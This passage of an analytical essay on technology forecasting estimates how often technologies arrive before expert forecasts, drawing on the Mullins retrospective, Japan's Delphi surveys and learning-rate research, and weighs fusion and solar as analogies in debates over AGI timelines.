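| Hubble Space Telescope | $1.5 billion | 1990 | Launched in April 1990 with a flawed mirror, which astronauts corrected for in December 1993 |

One of the five, the genome project, finished early, which is 20%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The list also isn't quite neutral. The genome project's leaders published it in the month they announced their success, to show how cheap the project had been, so the genome was bound to be on it.

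Even these five are hard to score. Hubble met its target, but the telescope was nearly ready to launch by 1990, and NASA had once planned to launch it in 1983. The space station and the climate satellites reached orbit, but not in the form the government had proposed. The collider was never completed. One of its main goals was to find the Higgs boson, and physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found it with a different machine in 2012. Scoring the discovery instead of the machine might change the collider's result from a failure to 13 years late.

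### Hundreds of old forecasts

Larger samples come from scoring old forecasts in bulk. Open Philanthropy commissioned one such study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including a RAND Corporation poll of experts, two NASA studies of the future of space technology, and *The Limits to Growth*. Every forecast looked at least ten years ahead. Researchers searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and were able to settle 435 cases. Of these, 128 concerned technology and the rest concerned population, the economy, energy, the environment or natural resources.

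A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened from 1997 to 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded, compared with 37% of the technology forecasts.

To judge whether that is any good, Mullins worked out how often a blind guess would succeed. The guesser's event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span, so

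chance of success = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × t) / 59

where t is the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year guess has a 7 in 59 chance, or 12%, and a 30-year guess has a 19 in 59 chance, or 32%. Over all periods from 1 to 36 years, the average is 21%.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, clearly better than blind guessing. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, though the sample was too small to be sure. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing, but the test doesn't show this. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, looked for strong evidence against that assumption, and found none. A lack of strong evidence against a method doesn't show that it is better than guessing.

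The formula also helps to explain why success rates hardly varied with how far ahead the forecasts looked. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for ten years (36% against 34%), but the formula gave them a window at least twice as wide. The same firm's earlier work did find a difference. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of 300 forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

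Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. With 12 extreme cases excluded, the events came on average about a year before their forecast dates. This average includes only events that have happened, so it doesn't show that about half of all forecast events arrive early. Of the 435 events, 187 had no date of arrival, in most cases presumably because they still hadn't happened.

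The 1964 RAND poll supplied nearly all the study's expert forecasts. With three extreme cases left out, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts came true at some point, on average six years sooner than expected. The other 39 events had not happened by the time of the study, more than half a century after the poll, so looking only at the 19 would make experts seem far too cautious.

The report doesn't give the number of events that came early by more than the allowed margin, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Apart from the 12 extreme cases, 84 events happened outside their windows. If those split evenly between early and late, 42 were early. Nine of the extreme cases were also early, for a total of 51 out of 435, or about 12%. Another 35% came more or less on time, and 53% came late or not at all.

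Even 12% may be too high, because five of the nine extremely early events had already happened at the time of the forecast. The RAND experts, for instance, expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers reasonably suspected that they had misunderstood forecasts like this one, so some of the most extreme early arrivals in the data are probably misreadings.

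### Japan's expert polls

Japan has polled experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, and Japanese researchers regularly check whether the forecasts came true. The polls use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The published date for each topic is the median, so half of the experts expected the technology by then and half later.

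*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) covers the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics, many repeated from one survey to the next. By 2009, panels of experts judged that about 70% had come true fully or in part. That is twice Mullins's success rate, but the Japanese panels didn't check whether a technology had arrived near its forecast date, because they often couldn't tell the year it arrived. They also counted partial success. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports full and partial success separately, based on a check made about 20 years after each survey.

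| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The experts typically expected topics to take 15 to 20 years, so most should have arrived by these checks. Most had arrived at least partly, so the experts look reasonably accurate if partial success counts. If only full success counts, they look far too optimistic, since between 72% and 90% of topics were late or still to come.

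The fall from 28% to 10% may partly reflect changes in the questions, not just a decline in skill. Topics that experts expected fairly soon made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering. Panels tended to mark these topics as partly realised.

The best figure for early arrivals comes from Yokoo, who reports that 20–30% of the topics not yet due at the 20-year checks had already come true, fully or in part. In the 1992 survey, 13 of the 1,149 topics were more than five years early. The true number may be higher, because the 2009 check could only identify such early arrivals among topics forecast for 2015 or later. But none of the 13 was more than partly realised, and some of the judgements are hard to accept. The panels decided that AI imitating the brain's thought processes,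 forecast for 2017, had partly arrived by 2009, three years before neural networks began their run of striking results. They said the same of a balance in the Earth's heat budget, forecast for 2016.

Cloning is a better example of early arrival. Experts who answered the sixth survey just before February 1997 expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. That month, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The forecast in the first survey was more accurate, as experts in 1971 had expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000.

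Experts were also too optimistic about other topics, as they were about fusion. In 1977 they expected that a way to stop cancers from spreading would exist in 16 years, by 1993. In 1992 they expected it in another 15 or 19 years, by 2007 or 2011, depending on which panel of specialists set the question. The ninth survey, completed in 2010, forecast the technique for 2023 and its general use for 2032. The 1992 survey also forecast an HIV vaccine by 2003.

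Whether a technology counts as having arrived can depend on how the survey topic was worded. From 1987 the surveys asked about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The forecast date moved from 1998 to 2004, and in 2009 the expert panels marked the topic as unrealised. Yet solar power was growing much faster than energy agencies expected. Ordinary solar panels now exceed 20%, but they don't count because they are made of crystalline silicon. Similarly, the experts expected an international telephone-based data network, ISDN, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

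The Institute for Future Engineering's more recent *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reached a similar overall figure, finding that about 70% of 1,596 topics had come true fully or in part. Most of the topics came from the sixth and seventh surveys, of 1997 and 2001, and 147 came from the fifth and had been marked as unrealised by earlier panels. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports, sent the unclear cases to a network of experts, and then had specialists review the results.

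### Computing and other fields

Averages like these hide large differences between fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists scored the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% were correct in computing and communications, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field.

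The Japanese surveys show a similar pattern. Information and communications had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy had a low one. Forecasts for medicine and biology erred in both directions. The 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2009, but 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of that year, compared with only one or two each in energy and space. Yokoo suspects that experts habitually give biology distant dates because they assume it must take a long time. Some of their forecasts for cancer and HIV, however, were too optimistic.

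These figures give some support to the view that AI is unlike fusion, since AI is a kind of computing and fusion is a kind of energy. But a high success rate in computing doesn't mean that computing technologies arrive early, because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts covered 33 years, and an innovation that appeared in 1999 counted as much as one that appeared in 1970. Albright's results show that forecasters of the 1960s mostly knew what computers would eventually do, but provide much less evidence about whether they could predict the timing.

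Accuracy rates also depend on who does the scoring. Albright used a panel, but many forecasters score their own predictions. The futurist Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time and wrong only 3% of the time. Those rates are far above the 35% that Mullins found, but the forecasts and scoring rules differed, so bias in self-scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

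### Construction schedules

People often take a base rate for lateness from the work of Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar who has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of them kept to both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. The share that finished on time must be somewhat higher than 8.5%, since some projects finish on time but over budget.

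After inflation, solar projects cost on average 1% more than planned, wind farms 13%, railways 39% and nuclear power stations 120%. Flyvbjerg argues that solar farms stay closer to budget because they consist of thousands of identical panels, which crews quickly learn to install, whereas a nuclear station is one enormous object that is useless until it is complete.

Flyvbjerg's data cover projects to build things that engineers already knew how to build. The schedule starts when somebody approves a project, by which time most of the inventing is over. The data are therefore not enough to justify grouping fusion with nuclear power and AI with solar. Solar farms now finish close to budget, although cheap panels arrived about two decades late. The first fission reactor came quickly, but the power stations that followed are among the worst projects in the data.

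A construction project also can't finish very early. A bridge due in five years might open six months early and could easily open ten years late, but an invention that experts place 50 years away can arrive in two. Construction data will therefore make early arrival look rarer than it is for inventions. The data are more useful for machines that already have a design and a site, such as the ITER reactor in France.

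### Vague, pending and abandoned

Mullins's researchers had to define vague terms before they could score any forecasts. They took "soon" to mean one to five years and "likely" to mean that the forecaster expected the event, and they excluded forecasts that something "may" happen. Even so, 41% of the forecasts they scored needed at least moderate interpretation. They could not score another 326 for lack of time or evidence. If vague forecasts fail more often than clear ones, the true success rate is below 35%, but nobody knows whether they do.

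Some of the correct forecasts were also easy to make, such as the forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. A base rate that combines such forecasts with predictions of flying cars and cancer cures is a poor guide to any of them.

Pending forecasts cause a different bias. Suppose experts forecast 100 technologies for the year 2000, and 25 have arrived early, 25 have arrived late and 50 haven't arrived by 2018. The early ones make up half of the arrivals but only a quarter of the technologies forecast. If the remaining 50 all arrive eventually, the share of arrivals that were early will fall to 25%. Scoring forecasts soon after their dates therefore overstates this share, because the late technologies haven't had time to arrive.

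Abandoned projects never arrive, and studies differ in how they count them. Mullins counted them as failures. Farmer and Lafond's test of cost trends left out technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, which made progress look more reliable than it was. In the Japanese surveys, many unrealised topics, such as ISDN, had lost their purpose. Counting these as late makes forecasters look too optimistic about progress, when they were wrong about which technology would be adopted.

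Collections of forecasts have one large bias in the other direction, because they can't include a technology that nobody forecast, however suddenly it arrived. They may therefore miss some of the biggest surprises. Yokoo points out that the Delphi method tends to lose the opinions of far-sighted minorities and that important technologies may have escaped the surveys altogether.

### A range for the base rate

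Mullins's data and the Japanese surveys agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. About 57% of Mullins's events eventually happened, and if half of those came before their dates, roughly 28% of all the forecast events were early. In the Japanese checks, 20–30% of topics that weren't yet due had already arrived. Counting partial successes inflates that figure, while omitting topics that arrived between the check and their forecast date lowers it.

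A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that 20–30% of technologies arrive before the date forecast by a panel or official study, and that about 10% arrive long before it. The second figure could be close to zero under a strict definition of arrival, since none of Japan's 13 very early topics was fully realised. Both figures should probably be higher for biology, where experts seem to choose distant dates by habit.

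If the dates were well-calibrated medians, half of the technologies would beat them. Only one in four or five did, which suggests that experts' dates have generally been too optimistic, even when the experts had nothing to sell. But early arrival is still common enough that no single case should astonish anyone, and a list of ten or twenty famous cases is about what one would expect from several hundred forecasts.

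## What the early arrivals share

If about one technology in four beats its official forecast, it would help to know in advance which ones will. The table compares fusion with five technologies that arrived early, using seven features that might set early arrivals apart.

| Case | Whose forecast | Working method at the time | Unit built | One trial-and-error cycle | Use of partial success | Money and rivalry | What counted as done |
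|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | The project's own leaders | Yes, but too slow | Short DNA reads, repeated millions of times | Hours or days | High: researchers used the draft | About $3 billion; race with Celera | Nearly all the useful sequence, with gaps |
| Solar | IEA, energy modellers | Yes, panels on sale | Identical panels | Weeks or months on a factory line | High: every panel makes power | Subsidies; competing factories | A capacity or a price |
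| COVID vaccines | Superforecasters, vaccine experts | Partly: no mRNA vaccine had approval | Many candidates, then identical doses | Months per trial | High: 50% efficacy was enough | Billions from governments; many companies | Emergency authorisation |
| Flight | Wilbur Wright, Newcomb, a newspaper | No, only gliders | One small machine, often rebuilt | Minutes per glide, months per machine | Low | Little money; rival inventors | A flight of under a minute |
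| Fission | Rutherford, Fermi | No | Dozens of experimental piles | Weeks or months per pile | Low | Wartime money; fear of Germany | A chain reaction with almost no power |
| Fusion (late) | Bhabha, Congress, companies | No | A few machines costing billions | Years per machine | Scientific only | Public programmes, lately private rivals | A power station selling electricity |

Many of these entries are judgement calls, and there are only six cases. If every entry were decided by a coin toss, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the seven features would separate fusion perfectly from the other five cases. The HIV vaccine and the solar targets of the 1970s provide a better test. Both have a lot in common with the early arrivals, but they ran late.

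### Working methods

Sequencing and solar panels already worked when forecasters underestimated them, as did much of the science behind the COVID vaccines. But aeroplanes and nuclear chain reactions also came early, even though nobody had a working aeroplane in 1901 or a chain reaction in 1933. A working method also doesn't guarantee an early arrival. Solar cells were already powering spacecraft when specialists set their price target for 1985, and the industry missed that target badly.

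A working method gives forecasters something to measure. In a letter to Physics Today, a physicist with 60 years in the field argues that optimism can drive predictions about a technology until it is past its early, exploratory stage. The physicist also recalls that people used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always 30 years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. A technology can therefore miss many predicted dates and still succeed, though the missed dates don't help anyone predict the year.

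### Small, repeatable units

Small unit size is the shared feature with the most research behind it. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) calls an energy technology "granular" if its units are small, cheap and easy to multiply, and "lumpy" if they are large, expensive and hard to divide. The paper compares technologies on nine measures. The granular ones took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, and their costs fell faster with experience. They also had fewer parts and shorter lives, so manufacturers had more chances to replace them with something better.

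Some of these relationships are much stronger than others. Unit cost accounts for 80% of the variation in how long a technology lasts, but only 22% of the variation in how fast it spreads. Unit size accounts for a third of the variation in learning rates.

*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) covers learning rates alone, for 41 technologies. On average, a unit ten times smaller went with a learning rate 1.5 percentage points higher. A solar panel is about three million times smaller than a large nuclear reactor, so the paper's fitted line would give it an advantage of about ten points. If two technologies start at the same cost and each grow from one megawatt to a million megawatts, a gap of six points (11% against 17%) leaves the one with the lower rate more than four times as expensive. But unit size explained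 only 22% of the variation in learning rates here too.

Size may matter mostly because it goes along with how complex a technology's design is and how much each customer or site needs it adapted. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) sort technologies by these two traits in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judges complexity by whether changing one component means changing many others. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without further changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look much the same everywhere, while nuclear power stations are complex and subject to different safety rules in each country.

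The product should be simple, but a complex manufacturing process helps. Schmidt says a stone axe takes about five steps to make, so there is little to improve, whereas a solar panel takes hundreds. Engineers who think of an improvement to a very large plant have to wait for someone to order the next one before they can try it.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a 2009 paper, turns the argument about complexity into a formula. In its model, engineers keep trying changes to a design, and average cost falls as

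cost ∝ n^(−1/(dγ))

where n is the number of attempts, γ is the difficulty of improving a single component, and d is roughly the number of components that have to change together at the design's worst bottleneck. Suppose γ is 1. If components can change one at a time, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If three must change together, the same doubling cuts the cost by 21%, and if ten must, by only 7%. The model assumes that most changes are random attempts, which real engineers would dispute, but it shows why tightly connected designs could improve slowly even with good people working on them.

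Fusion does poorly on all of these traits. Tang et al. (2026) estimated from fusion plants' large size, extraordinary complexity and intermediate need for customisation that their cost would fall by 2–8% per doubling. Existing projections assume 8–20%. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse et al., 2026) analysed 56 sources on fusion costs and found that the projected costs of mature plants imply learning rates of more than 30%. The cost would halve by the fourth plant at a 30% rate, but halving it would take about nine plants at 20% and more than 300 at 8%. Nobody has built a fusion plant yet, so Tang et al.'s range assumes that fusion will behave like the other technologies in the data.

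There are good objections to this whole line of research. Sweerts and his co-authors acknowledge that published learning rates come from different methods and that technologies at different stages of maturity may not be comparable. Most of the technologies with high learning rates in their study are household or other energy-using devices, so the apparent effect of size may partly reflect the type of product. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) finds that a substantial part of the fall in cost for several technologies came from building bigger. In offshore wind, costs rose with the number of turbines installed but fell as the turbines got larger. Wilson and colleagues point to cars, which are fairly small units but spread slowly because they needed roads and changed how people lived. Malhotra and Schmidt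 say that researchers still need a systematic, replicable way to rate complexity and customisation. Without one, researchers may be tempted to call a technology complex because its costs didn't fall.

A more basic problem is that these studies measured costs and adoption, and none of them checked whether the technologies beat their forecasts. A technology that improves quickly will still be late if forecasters expect it to improve even faster. This happened with solar in the 1970s, when panels were as small and repeatable as they are now. An HIV vaccine would also come in small, identical doses, and it is late too. Small unit size is a good reason to expect steady improvement, but a forecaster who knows about it may have already allowed for it, or allowed too much.

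### Fast trials and useful failures

The length of a trial-and-error cycle is a better test, because it distinguishes the two vaccines. Pfizer's trial had enough cases for an answer in under four months, while the HIV trial in Thailand followed each volunteer for about three and a half years. The Wrights could test a glider many times in a day, and Fermi's team could build another pile within weeks. Fusion researchers can fire an existing machine fairly often, but a new design requires a new machine. The studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected typically assume that a plant takes six to eight years to build.

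Solar's missed targets are the exception, because engineers in the 1970s could make and test a new cell quickly. Building a large factory, which investors wouldn't fund without customers, could be called the slow step, but that changes what counts as a cycle after seeing the result. Faster trials also can't replace a missing idea. They would have shown HIV researchers sooner that their vaccines didn't work, which would have been valuable, but the researchers would still have needed a better vaccine.

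Partial success helps to pay for the next attempt if it is useful to someone. Early solar panels were expensive, but satellite operators bought them, and half a genome was useful to someone looking for a gene on that half. A vaccine with 31% efficacy wasn't good enough to license, and a fusion machine that produces a third of the power put into its fuel produces no surplus power to sell. However, flight and fission arrived early even though the first aeroplane could carry nobody anywhere useful and the first reactor gave almost no power. Solar panels did have buyers in the 1970s, but far too few to meet the targets. Useful partial success seems to matter most during the decades of development after a technology first works.

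### Money, rivalry and the finishing line

Money and competition probably sped up the genome project, the vaccines and the reactor. The Wrights had little money but still beat the head of the Smithsonian. Large public programmes dominated fusion research for decades (DIW Berlin, 2026), so it had some money but little commercial competition. Its supporters can fairly add that Congress never paid for the 1980 plan, and a similar defence applies to the solar targets. HIV researchers have had decades of public funding and several competing approaches, but still have no vaccine. Money seems to speed up work once people know roughly what to do, and to help much less before that.

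Companies are now competing to build fusion plants, which will better test whether money and organisation caused the delay, as some of fusion's supporters have argued. *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) reports that over half of 53 fusion companies expect to supply electricity to the grid in the early 2030s. If they do, those supporters will look right.

Some of fusion's bad reputation comes from being held to a harder standard than fission. The first fission reactor, Fermi's pile, counted as a success because it sustained a reaction, whereas fusion is expected to run a power station at a competitive price. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) notes that the National Ignition Facility passed a gain of 1 without a blanket (the layer around the fuel that would capture heat and make tritium) or any means of extracting energy.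 If that counts as fusion's equivalent of Fermi's pile, fusion arrived in 2022, still 47 years after the date implied by Bhabha's forecast. Judging fission by its first grid power station moves its arrival from 1942 to 1954, which is still quick for a technology Rutherford had called moonshine.

A common standard narrows the difference between fission and fusion but does not remove it. Whether the genome project was early or late depends on the definition used.

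### The forecaster

A simpler explanation is that cautious institutions predict too little and enthusiasts promise too much. The best evidence comes from cases where different forecasters made predictions about the same technology. Solar missed the dates set by people who wanted to build panels, then beat the projections of an energy agency. The COVID vaccines arrived before the superforecasters expected them, but in far smaller quantities than the head of Operation Warp Speed had promised. The properties of panels or vaccines can't explain why each beat one forecast and fell short of another.

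Projections of the future also differ by author. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, compiled 1,550 scenarios, whose figures for solar capacity in 2050 differ by a factor of about a hundred. Much of the spread was associated with features such as the type of organisation behind the scenario, the energy model and the policy assumptions. The scenarios used by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change consistently had less solar power and higher costs than the others.

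Some cases don't fit this explanation. The genome project's leaders wanted money from Congress and still beat their own deadline. Fauci ran a government institute that was working on a vaccine, and one was ready by the end of 2020, as he had hoped. The Japanese panels and the RAND experts mostly had nothing to promote, but most of the technologies they forecast came late or not at all. Wilbur Wright did not speak for a cautious institution, but he was too pessimistic about his own invention.

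The review for the University of Technology Sydney found that the IEA's Outlooks underestimated solar power but overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture. The agency used much the same methods for all three, but solar power is simple and standardised, while the other two are complex. The research on unit size would predict these errors if the agency didn't distinguish enough between the two kinds of technology. Three technologies are a small sample, and the reviewer suspected bias, but the pattern suggests that errors depend on more than who makes the forecast. A reader given a date for a new technology has reason to ask both who chose it and whether the forecaster assumed the right speed of improvement for that kind of technology.

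### Where AI fits

Where AI belongs in the comparison depends on whether "AI" means current systems or AGI. The entries below use the LessWrong post that compares AGI with fusion and sources from the earlier account of AI forecasts.

| Feature | Present systems | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose forecast | Mainly outsiders on tests, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Mixed: Metaculus users expect it around 2033, LEAP's experts around 2050, on different definitions |
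| Working method | Yes: language models drove the test results that the Forecasting Research Institute scored | Disputed: the LessWrong post says that scaling up existing designs won't be enough |
| Unit and repeatability | Software run in many copies: Quanta Magazine reports 10,000 agents on one problem | Disputed: software might do for LEAP's office jobs, but the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review cover every task |
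| Trial-and-error cycle | Can be short: 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes result, according to Quanta Magazine | Unclear: Sarma and colleagues separate a first capability from its wide use, which takes longer to test |
| Use of partial success | High: Epoch AI puts three companies' annualised revenue at $30.4 billion in 2025 | High, but LEAP's definition gives no credit for most office jobs, only for all of them |
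| Money and rivalry | Plenty of both: Epoch AI's figure covers three competitors | The same companies; the LessWrong post's complaint about small budgets is out of date |
| What counts as done | Often exact: Quanta Magazine reports a proof that passed a check in Lean | Disputed: Sarma and colleagues show how far survey dates move with the wording |

Present AI systems look a lot like the early cases. They already work, customers pay for imperfect versions, and developers can test many changes quickly. The resemblance is weakest in the unit being built. Running another copy of a model is like installing another solar panel, but training a leading model is a large, expensive project, and a change to one part of the training can affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. By Schmidt's test, that makes the design fairly complex even though the product is easy to copy.

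The need for customisation may explain some of AI's uneven record. A chatbot is nearly the same everywhere, while a driverless car must handle each new city and a radiology system must fit each hospital's work. An AGI that only had to exist in a laboratory could avoid most of this adaptation, but one that had to replace workers across the economy could not, unless it were good enough to do the adapting itself. People disagree about whether it would be.

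If outsiders were again too cautious and sellers too hopeful, AGI would come later than company leaders say and earlier than LEAP's median of 2050. The first prediction already has some support, since Musk's date of 2025 has passed. The second is less certain because LEAP's experts are a panel much like the ones in Japan, which usually named dates that were too early.

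## Fusion and solar as comparisons in AI timeline debates

People have argued for more than twenty years about which past cases AI resembles, and the two who began the argument disagreed about whether the question makes sense.

### Reference class tennis

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to a futurist mailing list, Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture how one innovation will happen (the inside view) instead of looking at how long similar innovations took (the outside view). He cited Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who had written that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate if people apply both methods with equal skill.

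Yudkowsky (2005) answered that no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view of its date, and that people tend to choose an analogy once they know what answer they want. Hanson thought one could still collect all predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and check how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposes such a class already has a good idea of what it will show, and he asked why one should not use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. Nobody keeps a list of predictions of unprecedented events, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what to include.

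*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) summarises an outside-view forecast that Hanson made in 2008 from past growth rates. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, human hunters doubled their numbers every 230,000 years, farmers did so every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each stage was dozens or hundreds of times faster than the last, and Hanson extrapolated that the next would double every week or two. Yudkowsky replied at the time with a parable, *The Outside View’s Domain*, in which Plato argues that since waking follows sleep, life must follow death. Hanson protested that he meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and usually get less.

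A LessWrong user called taw then classed the same future with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of zero. Hanson and taw had both taken an outside view of AI, but Hanson's led to an economy that doubles every fortnight or faster, while taw's led to no such transformation. This is what Yudkowsky meant by reference class tennis. To show that he could do the same, he grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life, which implies that anyone who expects business as usual will look foolish.

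Yudkowsky accepted the experiments behind the outside view, which bases forecasts on how similar past cases turned out. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The date shoppers finished last year is a good predictor because this year is so similar. Elsewhere on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster looking 20 years ahead has a hundred possible reference classes to choose from, and that choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

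Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said inside and outside views differ only in degree, with outside views using surface features that have proved useful in many cases and inside views relying on longer chains of inference about hidden causes. He suggested comparing the track records of the concepts each side relies on, which in Yudkowsky's case included "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another LessWrong user argued that the outside view works over decades. People feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, but a forecaster who ignored the details and expected the economy to keep growing by 2–3% a year would have done better. Yudkowsky thought these examples might be cherry-picked, since things turned out the same as last time in all of them. He listed some surprises, including flight, nuclear weapons and the internet.

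The growth example is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but it extrapolates from a long series of measurements of a single quantity. Someone who forecasts AGI by comparing it with fusion has only the history of a different technology to work from.

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had once urged people to take the outside view more often, but he found them applying the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for other people's biases, and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Experiments support forecasting from a reference class, and Kokotajlo thought the other practices were getting undeserved credit from that evidence. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

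Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". He suggested treating a comparison as an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Another forecaster thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because most intellectuals still pay too little attention to such evidence.

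The comparisons of AI with fusion and with solar power are both analogies in this sense, because a class with one or two members can hardly pass Yudkowsky's test. They may still be informative, but experiments on shopping and student essays provide no evidence for them.

### The fusion argument in 2026

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* avoids this problem by comparing the obstacles facing the two technologies instead of their records of missed dates. According to the post, fusion has three advantages over AGI: known physical laws, an agreed blueprint and much more money. Commenters disputed all three, and some of the facts have changed since then.

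One commenter replied that knowing the physical laws is useful because it lets physicists work out how hard fusion is and which approaches can't succeed, but it doesn't make fusion easy. The same commenter recalled the three-metre-gauge railways that Hitler planned to build across Europe. They needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built them, whereas people have since walked on the Moon.

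As of 2026, there is still no agreed theory of what AGI requires. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues against expecting AI progress to stop soon, but even he says nobody understands what intelligence is or why models improve so regularly with scale. But AI has improved enormously without such a theory, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than it seemed that AGI is far off.

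A commenter disputed the point about the blueprint, denying that scientists agree tokamaks will ever supply useful energy. The author answered that about 99% of people who have studied fusion think current technology could produce a tokamak with a gain above 1, though a power station would require much more. The author also gave less than even odds that fusion would achieve "positive energy" by 2035, ITER's target date at the time. ITER's schedule has since slipped, but SPARC may reach that goal first.

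For AGI, the post reported a general consensus that existing designs would fail at any scale. There is no such consensus now. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an EA Forum post, still takes this view and lists six missing pieces: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It says language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to believe of reliability, because models can now usually complete much longer software tasks than before. In November 2026, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious. The same month, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) pointed out that pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea of imminent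 superintelligence seriously.

Funding has changed most since the post was written. One commenter objected even then that the post should have compared ITER's construction cost with what all AI researchers spend on hardware over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. As of 2026, the post is wrong on either measure. Fusion's roughly €20 billion of public and private money was spread over four years, whereas by the end of 2025 customers were paying just three AI companies at a rate of $30.4 billion a year. Revenue isn't a research budget, but AI companies can spend it on research, and fusion companies have no electricity to sell.

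Anyone who accepted the post's reasoning should therefore now count funding in AGI's favour, though another of the original objections limits how much it should count. A commenter argued that fusion's funding reflected only what politicians and laypeople believed and was not evidence about the technology. AI's funding likewise shows that investors are optimistic, but they could be wrong.

Other replies didn't fit the three premises. One commenter noted that uncontrolled fusion has existed for about 70 years, in bombs, and that the hard part is controlling it. AGI wouldn't need such fine control to keep running, so it might be more like the bomb than the reactor. But the commenter added that fusion happens naturally in stars, whereas nobody has ever observed AGI in nature. Others disagreed about the forecasting record. One thought AI experts consistently overestimate how long progress will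 take, while another thought people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Both had a point, since the founders of AI were much too optimistic and many recent forecasters have been too cautious.

People still compare AI with fusion. In *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, Chambers (2026) expects AGI to remain that far off. But according to the magazine article Chambers quotes, expected dates have moved closer as AI has improved. If AGI were staying the same number of years away, those dates would have moved later.

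The blogger at World of Weird Things thinks AGI is worse off than fusion, because physicists know that fusion happens and why they struggle to reproduce it, while computer scientists don't agree on what AGI is. The blogger compares a promise to build AGI by some date in the 2030s with the claim that a supplement "boosts the immune system". Chambers also complains about the lack of a definition. The complaint is fair, but it weakens the fusion comparison as well, because nobody can say that AGI is late without a definition of it.

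### The time-horizon trend

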